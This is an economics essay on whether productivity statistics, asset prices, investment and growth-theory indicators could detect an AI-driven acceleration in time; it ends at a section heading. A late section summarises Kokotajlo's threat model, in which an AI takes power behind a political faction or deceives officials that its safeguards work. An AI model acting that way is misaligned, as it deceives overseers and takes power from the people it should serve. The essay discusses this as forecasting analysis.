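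For the second quarter of 1998, the retrospective probability of high growth was 65% and the real-time probability was 45%. The real-time probability first passed 90% with data up to the first quarter of 1999. Kahn and Rich wrote in October 2003 that their method would have detected the switch within one quarter, but they measured from the date the model assigned to the switch in hindsight. Most economists now date the switch to the end of 1995, more than three years before the real-time probability passed 90%. Most forecasters accepted the change in 1999 or 2000, so the model would have detected it about a year before they did, at best.

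The 2003 test also used revised data and took its growth rates and switching probabilities from a sample that included the boom, neither of which was possible in 1998. The 2006 study dealt with the revisions by using the data as they stood each August. The probability rose clearly in the 1998 data and was close to its final value in the 1999 data, so the model probably would have detected the change at the time, but not quickly.

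Its success in the 1990s came after several false alarms.

| Year | Probability of high growth in real time | Probability with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 72% | 10% |
| 1986 | 82% | 8% |
| 1992 | 67% | 5% |

False alarms tended to come during the productivity rebounds that usually follow recessions. Kahn and Rich argue that the table exaggerates the number of false alarms, because an economist in 1986 had not yet seen growth return to a high rate and would have assigned a lower probability to such a return. That is fair, but the lower probability would also have made an economist in 1998 slower to see the real change. The version of the model without pay and consumption gave fewer false alarms, but it was also the version whose results on the boom were still inconclusive in 2002.

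### A false alarm that was right

The slowdown of the mid-2000s was harder to recognize. From mid-2005, weak growth in pay raised the estimated probability that the economy had returned to low growth. BLS then revised the pay data upward, and by November 2006 the probability of low growth was below 5%. Kahn and Rich called the episode a brief false alarm and wrote that the trend was still close to 3%.

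Nine months later the estimate reversed, after revisions in the summer of 2007 lowered measured productivity growth over the previous three years. The model now assigned a high probability to a slowdown that had begun in 2004, so the 2005 alarm had been right.

The uncertainty then returned. According to Kahn and Rich (2011), in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, productivity seemed to have grown more than 6% in 2009, and by June 2011 the probability of low growth was only about 40%. In August 2011 another revision cut growth over the previous three years by more than half a percentage point, and the probability jumped to 90%. The Cleveland Fed study counts this slowdown among those the model detected within two years. The model did detect it by 2007, but would have given a different answer in late 2006 or early 2011.

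### The readings for 2025 and 2026

The 41% estimate from January 2025 also came largely from a revision. According to the Cleveland Fed (2025), the estimate had been below 5% until the latest data arrived, even though productivity had grown at an annualized rate of 3.6% over the last three quarters of 2023. In September 2024, BEA revised its accounts back to 2018. The revision raised measured annual growth since the third quarter of 2019 by 0.21 percentage points for productivity, 0.28 for consumption per hour and 0.35 for real hourly pay.

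Moving from 5% to 41% is an increase of about 2.6 in log odds. By the yardstick for productivity alone, 16 ordinary quarters of high growth would provide that much evidence, but here it arrived almost all at once. Small revisions can have such a large effect because they apply to many quarters and the evidence adds up. The reverse could also happen, as it did in 2007 and 2011.

Cline, Kahn and Rich were cautious about the result. They thought that some of the growth since 2023 came from a one-time recovery of supply chains after the pandemic, and that generative AI had spread too little to have contributed much. They wanted at least one more quarter of data, and probably several. Kahn posts a new estimate after each BLS productivity release.

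The San Francisco Fed study of May 2026 applied a different regime-switching model to one series at a time. With data through the end of 2025, the probability of high growth was 57% based on labor productivity and 21% based on utilization-adjusted TFP. Labor productivity growth has averaged 2.4% in the three quarters since, which by the simple rule above would raise the first probability to only about 60%.

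The 21% is slightly below an older estimate from the same family of models. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) estimated that TFP grows by about 2.0% a year in the high regime and 0.6% in the low one. It put the probability of low growth at the end of 2019 at about 75%, which leaves 25% for high growth. The data and the model have both changed since, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But on this measure, the case for a technology boom was no stronger three years after ChatGPT's release than before the pandemic. CSIS cites TFP growth of 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, which is below even the low regime's average and gives no reason to think the probability has risen since.

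Which of the two probabilities matters more depends on one's view of investment. Kahn and Rich prefer labor productivity because, in growth theory, firms can keep adding equipment per hour worked only if technology keeps improving. They attribute the computer investment of the late 1990s to rapid TFP growth among computer makers. That argument is weaker for the present boom because the United States imports most of its AI servers. Much of the TFP growth in making them therefore occurs in other countries, and American productivity benefits only as long as firms keep buying them.

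The San Francisco Fed's economists see the 1990s as grounds for cautious optimism. When they end the data in 1997, their model gives rising but inconclusive probabilities, and labor productivity looks more encouraging than TFP, much as today. They used revised data, so people at the time faced even more uncertainty.

The comparison shows that mixed signals can come before a boom, but not how often they do, because the study cuts off the data only at 1997. It does not test dates such as 1986 or 1992, when growth also seemed to be picking up but no boom followed. In Kahn and Rich's model, the probabilities during all three false alarms were higher than the 41% of 2025 or the San Francisco Fed's 57%. A reading near 50% would therefore probably appear from time to time even with no change in the trend.

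### Growth that fits neither rate

A model with two fixed growth rates can't easily classify recent productivity growth, because it is close to the 2.15% midpoint between them. Output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019 and 2.4% a year over the past two years. If growth were exactly 2.4% every quarter from now on, and the model assumed noise of 3 points, each quarter would add only 0.05 to the log odds of high growth. The probability of high growth would rise slowly for decades and then level off near 85%, because the model always allows for a switch back. The true trend might be 2.4%, but the model cannot represent a rate between its two fixed ones.

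The model does not allow for trend growth above 3.0%, which is a bigger problem for anyone worried about explosive growth. Suppose trend growth started at 1.3% and rose by one percentage point a year. The model would take about 17 quarters to raise its probability of high growth from 10% to 90%. It would correctly detect the increase, but it would forecast growth of about 3% when growth was already about 5.5% and still rising.

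Economists can instead let the trend growth rate drift in small steps, without assuming fixed rates. French (2005), in *A Nonlinear Look at Trend MFP Growth and the Business Cycle*, combined drift with regime switching to try to detect changes in TFP growth sooner. A drifting trend can follow growth to any level, but economists have to estimate its usual speed from past data. Because the trend has usually moved slowly, the model would attribute most of a sudden acceleration to noise.

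The switching probabilities have the same weakness, because the postwar record contains few switches. In the January 2003 version of their paper, Kahn and Rich put the chance of leaving the low regime at 1.6% a quarter, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the true chance could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The estimate is also an average over decades without AI. Somebody who thinks AI makes a switch much more likely would start from a higher probability and reach 90% sooner. The data cannot settle that disagreement quickly, because it is mostly about the starting probability.

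### Pandemic quarters

Extreme quarters can distort the estimates. With noise of 3 points, a single quarter of 20% growth would raise the probability of a high-growth trend from 10% to about 76%, although 20% growth is nearly as implausible under a 3.0% trend as under a 1.3% one. The pandemic data had a similar effect on Kahn and Rich's model, which showed signs of a switch to high growth in the data available in 2021. Those signs had largely disappeared a year later.

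Extreme quarters also make the noise look larger than it normally is. Suppose 80 ordinary quarters have noise of 2.5 points, and two pandemic quarters are 20 points above the trend and 10 points below it. Including the pandemic quarters raises the measured noise to 3.5 points, and the time needed to detect a 1.7-point rise increases from 19 quarters to 37.

Cline, Kahn and Rich therefore estimated the growth rates, noise and switching probabilities using only data through 2019, then applied them to later quarters. This is sensible, but it assumes that the economy has behaved since the pandemic as it did before. They were also looking into methods that handle such extreme figures directly.

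### Choosing the date after seeing the data

An older kind of test measures how much better a trend line fits the data if it can bend at a particular date. The result is an F statistic, which is larger when the bend improves the fit more. Textbooks give the value it must exceed to be statistically significant, meaning that a value this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the trend had not changed. That threshold is valid only if the economist chose the date without looking at the data. In practice, people notice an apparent speedup in growth and then test the date when it seemed to begin.

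In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) measured how often searching for a break date produces a false break. He generated 1,000 artificial histories of US output in which the trend never changed, then searched each one for the date with the largest F statistic. The textbook test found a significant break in 98% of them, partly because its threshold is too low for data of this kind even without a search. With a threshold that corrected for this, searching still produced a false break 65% of the time. To keep false breaks at 5%, the threshold had to rise from 3.1 to 10.2.

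The largest F statistic in the real data was 6.14, for a break in early 1950. Under the textbook test, the probability of such a value arising by chance is 0.3%, but after allowing for the search across dates it is more than 40%. A break in 1973 had an F statistic of 3.17, just enough to pass the textbook test. If the economist chose that date by searching the 1970s for a slowdown, a value that large would arise by chance 60% to 75% of the time.

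Economists now agree that growth slowed in the early 1970s, so the strict test missed a real change even with 14 years of data after it. Christiano accepts that the strictest threshold probably misses many real breaks. Econometricians have since developed better tests for breaks at unknown dates. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) reviews these tests and applies them to productivity in durable goods manufacturing. With any test, a threshold high enough to prevent most false alarms also delays the recognition of real changes.

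Regime-switching models reduce the problem of choosing a break date to fit the data, because they estimate the dates of switches along with the other parameters and assume in advance that a switch is unlikely. Comparing average growth before and after a chosen date has neither safeguard, so a researcher can try the end of 2019, the end of 2022 and the middle of 2023, and report the date with the biggest gap.

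The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a better break date to test than most because nobody picked it by looking at productivity data. The test does not find a break, even though the weak year before the release makes later growth look stronger. Productivity growth has averaged about 2.4% a year since 2022 on CSIS's figures, against 1.5% in 2007–19. With quarterly noise of 2.5 points, the standard error of that 0.9-point gap is about 0.8 points, counting the 12 quarters of 2023 to 2025. If the trend had not changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in four.

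## Indicators drawn from growth theory and asset prices

Confirming a one-point rise in the productivity trend takes years of quarterly data, and regime-switching models currently give mixed results. Some economists therefore look for other changes that growth theory predicts. If machines were taking over production, the owners of those machines would receive a growing share of national income, companies would invest more of their money in computers, and interest rates would probably move. Some of these changes could appear before growth speeds up, but all of them can also have causes unrelated to AI.

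The best-known list of such signs comes from William Nordhaus, who asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) how anyone could tell that an economy was nearing a "singularity", the point after which improvements in information technology make growth rise without limit. In practice, the paper uses a threshold of 20% growth a year, below Potlogea and Ho's 30%.

### Why cheaper computing may not speed up growth

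The cost of a standard computation fell 53% a year on average between 1940 and 2014, yet growth did not take off. Nordhaus argues that this is because production also needs labor, energy and materials, so the effect of cheap computing depends on how easily computing can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labor. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 14% more computing per worker, so they spend more on it relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 5% more and spend relatively less on it.

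If the elasticity stays above one, computing's share of costs grows as it gets cheaper, until it dominates the economy. If it stays below one, the share shrinks toward zero and the growth of labor sets the pace, an extreme form of the Baumol effect. Nordhaus's growth equation shows why the share matters so much:

output growth = capital's share × (growth in machines + yearly improvement in machines) + labor's share × growth in labor

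If the amount of labor is constant, the stock of machines grows 3% a year and machines improve 10% a year, output grows 5.2% a year when capital's share of income is 40% and 10.4% when it is 80%. Faster growth also leaves more output to invest, so the stock of machines grows faster than 3%, and growth rises again. In Nordhaus's simulation, which uses an elasticity of 1.25 and the same 10% improvement, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches 80% and goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also grow faster and faster, even though workers' share of income shrinks toward zero.

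### Nordhaus's six tests

Each test checks for something that must happen in this model as the economy approaches the singularity. The results use data up to about 2015.

| Test | Why the model predicts it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Otherwise cheaper computing stops mattering | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Each worker has more and better machines every year | Negative |
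| Rising capital share of income | Firms spend more on machines relative to wages | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Labor still limits production while machines pile up | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Firms shift investment to the equipment that improves fastest | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | Better computers would raise output in the industries that use them | Negative |

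The elasticity matters most because the other predictions depend on it, but it is very hard to measure. Estimates for capital as a whole are close to one, a value at which growth neither explodes nor stalls. For information capital, Nordhaus found evidence of an elasticity above one, although the figure for equipment may have been lower since 2000.

Nordhaus included the measurement test because people in Silicon Valley argued that official statistics missed the benefits of free apps and better devices. If companies' computers had been much better than the statistics showed, TFP growth would have jumped in the industries that use them, and it did not. In an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2015) estimated the unmeasured value of consumers' time on the internet at about $135 billion a year, or 0.7% of GDP, but the draft's assumptions (half an hour of personal use a day, worth $9 an hour more than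 what it replaced, for 245 million adults) give about $400 billion, or 2% of GDP. Spread over 20 years, even the larger figure would add only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus estimated how long the trends would take to reach the singularity. Capital's share of income had risen by 0.47 points a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% in about 2100. Labor's share is now 53.0%, which leaves 47% for everything else. At the same pace, that 47% would reach 80% in 2096, close to Nordhaus's estimate despite a decade of AI progress.

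But a straight-line projection is unreliable when a process is accelerating. In the simulation's setup, when capital's share is 40% and the stock of machines is growing 3% a year, the share rises only about 0.6 percentage points a year. That is close to what Nordhaus observed, so the data fit both a slow drift and the early part of an explosive path. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Are we approaching the singularity?* made the related criticism that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very opinionated model.

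The capital share is more useful for ruling out that a transformation is already under way. In the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 and labor's share falls from 60% to 45%. If that fall took four years, capital's share would rise by almost four points a year, eight times Nordhaus's trend. It has not yet risen at anything like that rate.

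### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Since 2026 a team that includes Brynjolfsson has maintained the Transformation Tracker, first called the Takeoff Tracker, which is a running version of Nordhaus's list of tests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes its method. The tracker keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and hidden productivity growth because the standard accounts omit it by definition.

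It dropped the ratio of capital to output because theory does not determine whether the ratio should rise or fall. Nordhaus expected it to rise, since capital would grow faster than output while labor still limited production. But once capital could drive growth alone, output per unit of capital would keep rising, so the ratio would fall.

The lab added several other series, for a total of 12.

| Indicator | Reading on July 1, 2026 |
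|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any industry | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
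| Software and research as a share of all business capital | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

The two supply-chain measures estimate capital's share of a dollar of spending by tracing the dollar back through every supplier. Suppose that, of a dollar spent on a circuit board, the factory pays 20 cents in wages, keeps 30 cents as profit, and spends 50 cents on parts. If the parts makers and their suppliers split that 50 cents evenly between wages and profit, capital's share of the dollar is 30 + 25 cents, or 55%. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid labor anywhere in the chain. Both measures are flat, though the one for electronics may be falling slightly.

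The tracker assigns each reading in five steps:

1. The team turns each series so that a rise points toward transformation. It converts shares into log odds, because a share cannot pass 100% and would look as if it were slowing down near the top.
2. It fits a straight trend line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the line tend to last.
3. It uses this model to simulate many artificial histories and fits the model again to each one, which allows for the chance that the original trend line is wrong.
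4. From each refitted model, it simulates values for the years after 2019. These values vary around the trend's level in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year.
5. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the same average of the simulated values. A real value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence. Values from the 80th percentile up to the 95th are mild evidence, values from the 95th up are strong evidence, and everything else is neutral.

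In its July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated six indicators neutral, four mild and two strong. It rated none contradictory and saw no decisive evidence of transformation. The May reading, which appears in the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026, last revised August 10), was seven neutral, three mild and two strong. The difference is the real interest rate, which moved from neutral to mild. An earlier edition of *Tracking the economic singularity* had already called interest rates "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution", and the lab kept that wording when it changed the category. A small move across a cutoff was therefore enough to change the count.

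### Six high readings out of twelve

If nothing had changed, each of the 12 indicators would have a 20% chance of landing above the 80th percentile, so on average about 2.4 would be mild or strong. The tracker shows six such readings. If the indicators were independent, six or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

However, the 12 indicators are not independent. Output growth and both kinds of productivity growth usually move together, as do energy use and electricity generation, and a boom in software spending affects more than one of the capital measures. Suppose the 12 behaved like four independent indicators, each counted three times. Six high readings would then mean that two of the four were high, and at least two would be high about 18% of the time. The true figure depends on how closely the series move together. The simulations do not capture this if they treat each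 indicator separately.

The flat baseline is a more serious problem. Suppose an indicator rises half a point every year and its yearly average has noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. By 2017 it would have risen 3.5 points from its 2010 level, enough to pass the 95th percentile of a flat range. It would have counted as strong evidence of acceleration before ChatGPT existed, even though its trend had not changed.

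Both strong readings appear to be of this kind. The lab itself describes the capital share and the share of software and research as continuing their historical upward trends, and Nordhaus's test of the capital share was already positive a decade ago. Four of the other ten indicators are high, compared with two expected by chance. Even if the indicators were independent, four or more would be high by chance about 12% of the time.

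The designers give two reasons for choosing the flat baseline. First, an indicator that was falling before 2019 has to climb back to a higher level before it counts as evidence, so a pause in the decline does not count. Second, they want a persistent trend or a lasting gain to count as evidence. A flat baseline makes sense for measuring how close the economy is to one that runs on capital alone, because the capital share has to rise a long way to get there, whatever started the rise. But a trend that predates modern AI is very weak evidence that AI has changed anything. The lab could address both questions by also publishing a reading against the extrapolated trend.

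The mild reading for information equipment reflects a real reversal, as the indicator's designers intended. This equipment's share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to the levels of the early 2000s. The cause is less clear because the lab measures the share at current cost. The rise in memory chip prices that Carollo and colleagues describe therefore makes existing equipment worth more even if nobody installs more.

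The count also gives preparations for a boom the same weight as the boom itself. Companies that build data centers buy information equipment and use more electricity, whether or not their customers ever produce more. The three indicators that measure growth directly are all neutral. A count of six would be far more alarming if the high readings came from growth in output and productivity.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

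The tracker's interest rate indicator is based on an argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. Lenders then have to be offered more, so the real interest rate, the rate after removing inflation, goes up. The same happens if people think AI may kill everyone, since savings are worth nothing to the dead. In a standard model:

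real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of catastrophe

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, each extra percentage point of growth that people expect with certainty raises the interest rate by one percentage point.

Interest rates rise less if the growth is uncertain. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will average 10% a year over the next decade, and otherwise expect 2%. Expected growth rises by 1.6 percentage points, but the ten-year rate rises by only about 1.2, because people value savings most if the boom doesn't happen. With a 5% chance of the boom, the rate rises by about 0.3 points. A 20% chance of extinction within the decade would add about 2.2 points to the rate.

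When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. By their reasoning, a large rise in long-term rates would be an early signal, available daily and never revised.

Other economists dispute the theory itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If growth gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If it brings new things worth saving for, such as a treatment that adds ten healthy years, they may want to save more, which would hold interest rates down.

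Who gains from AI can also affect interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households whose future control of AI labor depends on their wealth when the technology arrives. They compete for wealth in advance, and interest rates rise substantially before the breakthrough. A year later, Maresca reached the opposite result with a different model (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). There, growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding stocks instead of safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%.

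Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate in their model rises by only half a percentage point. Under their assumption about saving, growth that fast would raise the rate by several points if it were certain. Risk probably cancels most of that effect, as in the example above. The models therefore differ even on whether the safe rate rises or falls.

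| Model | What happens to growth | Safe real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Dramatic acceleration, or a risk of extinction | Rises a lot |
| Nordhaus | Rises without limit | Falls to zero |
| Maresca, 2025 | Automation shifts income to the owners of AI | Rises substantially, in advance |
| Maresca, 2026, quoted by Marginal Revolution | Rises from 2% to 11% a year | Falls to near zero |
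| Wachter and Wachter | Rises to about 7% a year, with large risks | Rises half a point |

Nordhaus's prediction seems inconsistent with the paper's equations. In the model, each machine produces more every year, which should raise both the return on capital and interest rates. The other disagreements come from reasonable differences over risk and who ends up owning the machines, and the data cannot yet settle them.

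Even if the theory is right, interest rates change for many other reasons. More government borrowing tends to raise them, and central banks also move them. Ten-year real yields in the United States rose by more than two percentage points during 2022 as the Federal Reserve fought inflation, and most of that rise came before ChatGPT's release. Ordinary bond yields also include compensation for expected inflation and for the risk that inflation turns out differently. The tracker mostly avoids this problem by using Treasury bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, but government debt and monetary policy still affect those bonds' yields.

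The AI boom can also raise interest rates even if no one expects fast growth. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in. If they borrow the difference, they compete with other borrowers for funds, which can push rates up.

Finally, investors may be wrong, and the market may be slow to correct them. A trader who expects an AI boom in ten years can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for nine years first. A trader who expects human extinction would not live to spend the profits. Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence that it isn't coming. A rise of half a percentage point would be weak evidence either way, because ordinary changes in debt and policy move rates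 at least as much.

### What investment implies

Bond prices reflect the views of investors who may never have thought about AI, but technology companies have thought about it a great deal, and their spending shows how much they are willing to risk on it. According to Wachter and Wachter, the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. Wachter and Wachter argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and ask how large a productivity boom would justify the spending.

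The model has an AI sector, the rest of the economy, and rare booms in productivity. To match the rise in investment projected through 2027, one boom has to multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. The paper then assumes a two-year window with a 50% chance each year of another increase of that size. If the two years are independent, there is a 25% chance of no increase, a 50% chance of one, and a 25% chance of two. Two increases would multiply the sector's productivity by about 7.

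The model's scenarios add a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, or roughly 1 to 12 points a year over four years, with AI making up 8% to 39% of the economy. The low end is about the size of Furman's forecast, and the high end is faster than the East Asian economies grew at their peak. So even if the companies are right to invest, their spending is consistent with very different growth rates.

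The long-run forecast of 7% growth depends partly on stock prices, because Wachter and Wachter tie the lasting chance of a boom to the value of the whole stock market. If investors are too optimistic, their optimism raises the growth forecast.

The five companies that Understanding AI follows (Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft) spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Their spending equaled 2.3% of GDP over the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025, and analysts expect it to be well over $1 trillion in 2027. Much of this money goes to imported equipment, so its direct effect on GDP is far smaller.

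The companies could recoup such sums without explosive growth. Suppose they invest $1 trillion a year, the assets last five years on average, and investors want a 10% return. Each year's investment then has to bring in about $264 billion a year for five years. Once five years of investment are in use, the companies need $1.3 trillion a year. That is about 4% of US GDP, though some of the customers are in other countries. The companies would need a lot of revenue, but they could take part of it from other software makers, which would not raise output.

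A company may also invest heavily in something it thinks will probably fail. Suppose it can spend $100 billion for a 20% chance of earning $600 billion. The expected payoff is $120 billion, so the investment is worth making even though the company would lose all $100 billion four times out of five. Companies with an existing business to protect, such as Google with its search engine, have another reason to spend, since falling behind in AI could cost them more than the data centers.

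Investment therefore reflects companies' beliefs, which can be wrong. Spending would look the same whether a boom or a disappointment followed the next year. The companies that laid America's broadband cables were also confident until their spending peaked in 2000, and several later went bankrupt. Technology companies now need outside money, so more people have to share their confidence. But a lender to Google needs to believe only that the company will survive, which its advertising business may ensure.

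Sales are a better test because customers are spending their own money on something they already use. Understanding AI argues that the case for a bubble has weakened over the past year, largely because AI revenue has more than kept pace with investment. That revenue is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether customers produce more with what they buy. The tracker's three direct measures of growth are still neutral on that question.

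## Whether the data would show an acceleration in time

Economists would need five to seven years of quarterly productivity data to confirm an acceleration as large as the one in the 1990s, but some AI researchers warn of events that could come much sooner. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, would happen in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, as Patel (2026) reported in *Paul Christiano*.

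Most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years, not months. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Official statistics would help little on that timescale. By the end of 2027, BLS should have published four more quarters of productivity growth. If growth had sped up by as much as it did in the 1990s, four quarters of typical data would raise a 10% probability of an acceleration to about 17%.

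### Decisive events before faster growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should care most about a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI could cause both this and faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and take different lengths of time, so faster growth need not come first.

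To speed up the world economy, AI would probably have to do a large share of people's work for less than their wages, and firms would have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Taking power might require only one very capable system, even if it were extremely expensive. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run and is the power behind a political faction. Its annual cost of $365 million would be about a thousandth of one percent of US GDP, too little to show up in growth statistics. A dangerous AI might not even need political power if it could persuade officials that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid.

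Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against leaning heavily on this analogy. An obvious weakness is that ships helped Europeans conquer and steam engines later raised growth, whereas the same AI model could plan a coup and answer a company's mail. Kokotajlo replies that if all the important abilities arrive together, events will move too fast for anyone to get a warning from GDP, and if they arrive separately, the dangerous ones may come first.

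Christiano disagreed. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another version of the essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected world growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier ones, so firms could deploy them before much better versions existed. His latest warning is hard to reconcile with that view, since a year leaves growth very little time to accelerate first.

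Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better proxy than GDP. That measure has already given a signal, most recently with Anthropic's stock market listing. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong about a boom.

### Progress that nobody has bought yet

Another of Kokotajlo's scenarios is a cold war in which governments or companies keep the best AI to themselves. A mild version already exists, because AI companies use new models internally before they sell them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone,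 one can still argue that progress has kept its old pace apart from a single jump, but that the acceleration is clear when the internal models are included.

National accounts treat research as investment and value it mainly at cost. If a company spends $1 billion on training a model, the accounts record roughly $1 billion of investment whether the model is mediocre or can do the work of a thousand engineers. A better model raises growth only when people use it to produce more. This is a sensible way to measure output, since customers gain nothing from a model they cannot use, but it makes GDP a poor guide to what a laboratory could do next month.

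### The productivity J-curve

Official figures can also miss gains at firms that already use AI. Furman and Brynjolfsson both expect a J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises, as Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in a 2021 paper. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) also cites a Census Bureau working paper that found this pattern among early users of industrial AI.

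The dip comes from investment that statisticians do not count. To use AI well, a firm has to clean up its data, retrain its staff and change its procedures. This work is an investment, like buying a machine, but most of it appears in the accounts as ordinary wages. Measured productivity falls because the statistics include the hours spent on this work but not what it produces.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. The firm moves some of them off production to reorganize the business around AI, and each year one worker spends on this raises everyone's output by half a percent from the next year on.

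| Year | Workers reorganizing the firm | Measured output | Measured growth | Growth if the reorganizing counts as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | | |
| 1 | 4 | 96.0 | −4.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 93.8 | −2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 97.5 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 105.6 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 112.0 | 6.1% | 1.8% |

Measured growth is too low at first and too high later, so a J-curve can hide a real boom or create a false one. An economist relying on measured growth here would see a slump and then a boom with 8% growth, although true growth never reached 4%.

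Uncounted investment in reorganization can keep hiding growth only if it keeps rising. If trend growth had risen by one point and measured growth had not changed, this investment would have to increase by about 1% of output every year. After three years it would equal 3% of output, which is possible and very hard to check. If trend growth had risen by eight points, about a quarter of the country's work would be going into reorganization after three years, which would be obvious. The J-curve is therefore a reasonable explanation for missing a gain of a point or so, but a poor one for missing explosive growth.

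### Goods whose prices collapse

John Wentworth's objection concerns how statisticians add up different goods. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth notes that real US GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. That seems far too low, because a laptop, an internet connection and a smartphone with detailed maps would each have cost at least a hundred times an average income in 1960, if anyone could have made them at all. Wentworth attributes the low figure to the use of recent prices in real GDP, which gives almost no weight to a good that has become very cheap, however much more of it people use.

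Suppose a country spends $95 a year on ordinary goods and $5 on AI. Production of ordinary goods never changes. Every year the price of AI falls by 90% and people use ten times as much, so they still spend $5 on it.

| | Growth at year-0 prices | Growth at year-3 prices | Chained growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 45% | 0.05% | 23% |
| Year 2 | 310% | 0.5% | 23% |
| Year 3 | 756% | 4.7% | 23% |

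At year-0 prices, output rises from $100 to $145 in the first year, because the tenfold increase in AI is worth $45. At year-3 prices, AI costs a thousandth as much as in year 0, and the same increase raises output only from $95.005 to $95.05.

The last column uses the method that BEA adopted in 1996. BEA calculates growth between two neighboring periods at the prices of each, then takes the geometric mean, which here is √(1.45 × 1.047) = 1.23. Wentworth acknowledges this method and thinks the lesson still holds over long periods. But his argument is weaker when applied to detecting an acceleration now, because the method gives AI a meaningful weight while its use is spreading.

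Chaining works only if statisticians record the fall in price. If they missed it in this example, they would see $5 of spending at an unchanged price every year and report no growth. GDP also counts only final products. When a law firm buys AI, the purchase is a cost of producing legal advice, and it raises GDP only if the firm produces more or better advice.

Wentworth expects that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because whatever AI did not make cheaper would dominate the total. That smoothness would come partly from how GDP is calculated and partly from real limits on the economy. The price of a good is roughly what the last unit is worth to its buyers, and the thousandth AI query of the day is usually worth much less than the first. If a country had unlimited AI but the same number of houses, housing would still limit its economy, and its GDP would correctly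 reflect that.

### Measuring AI output from computing power

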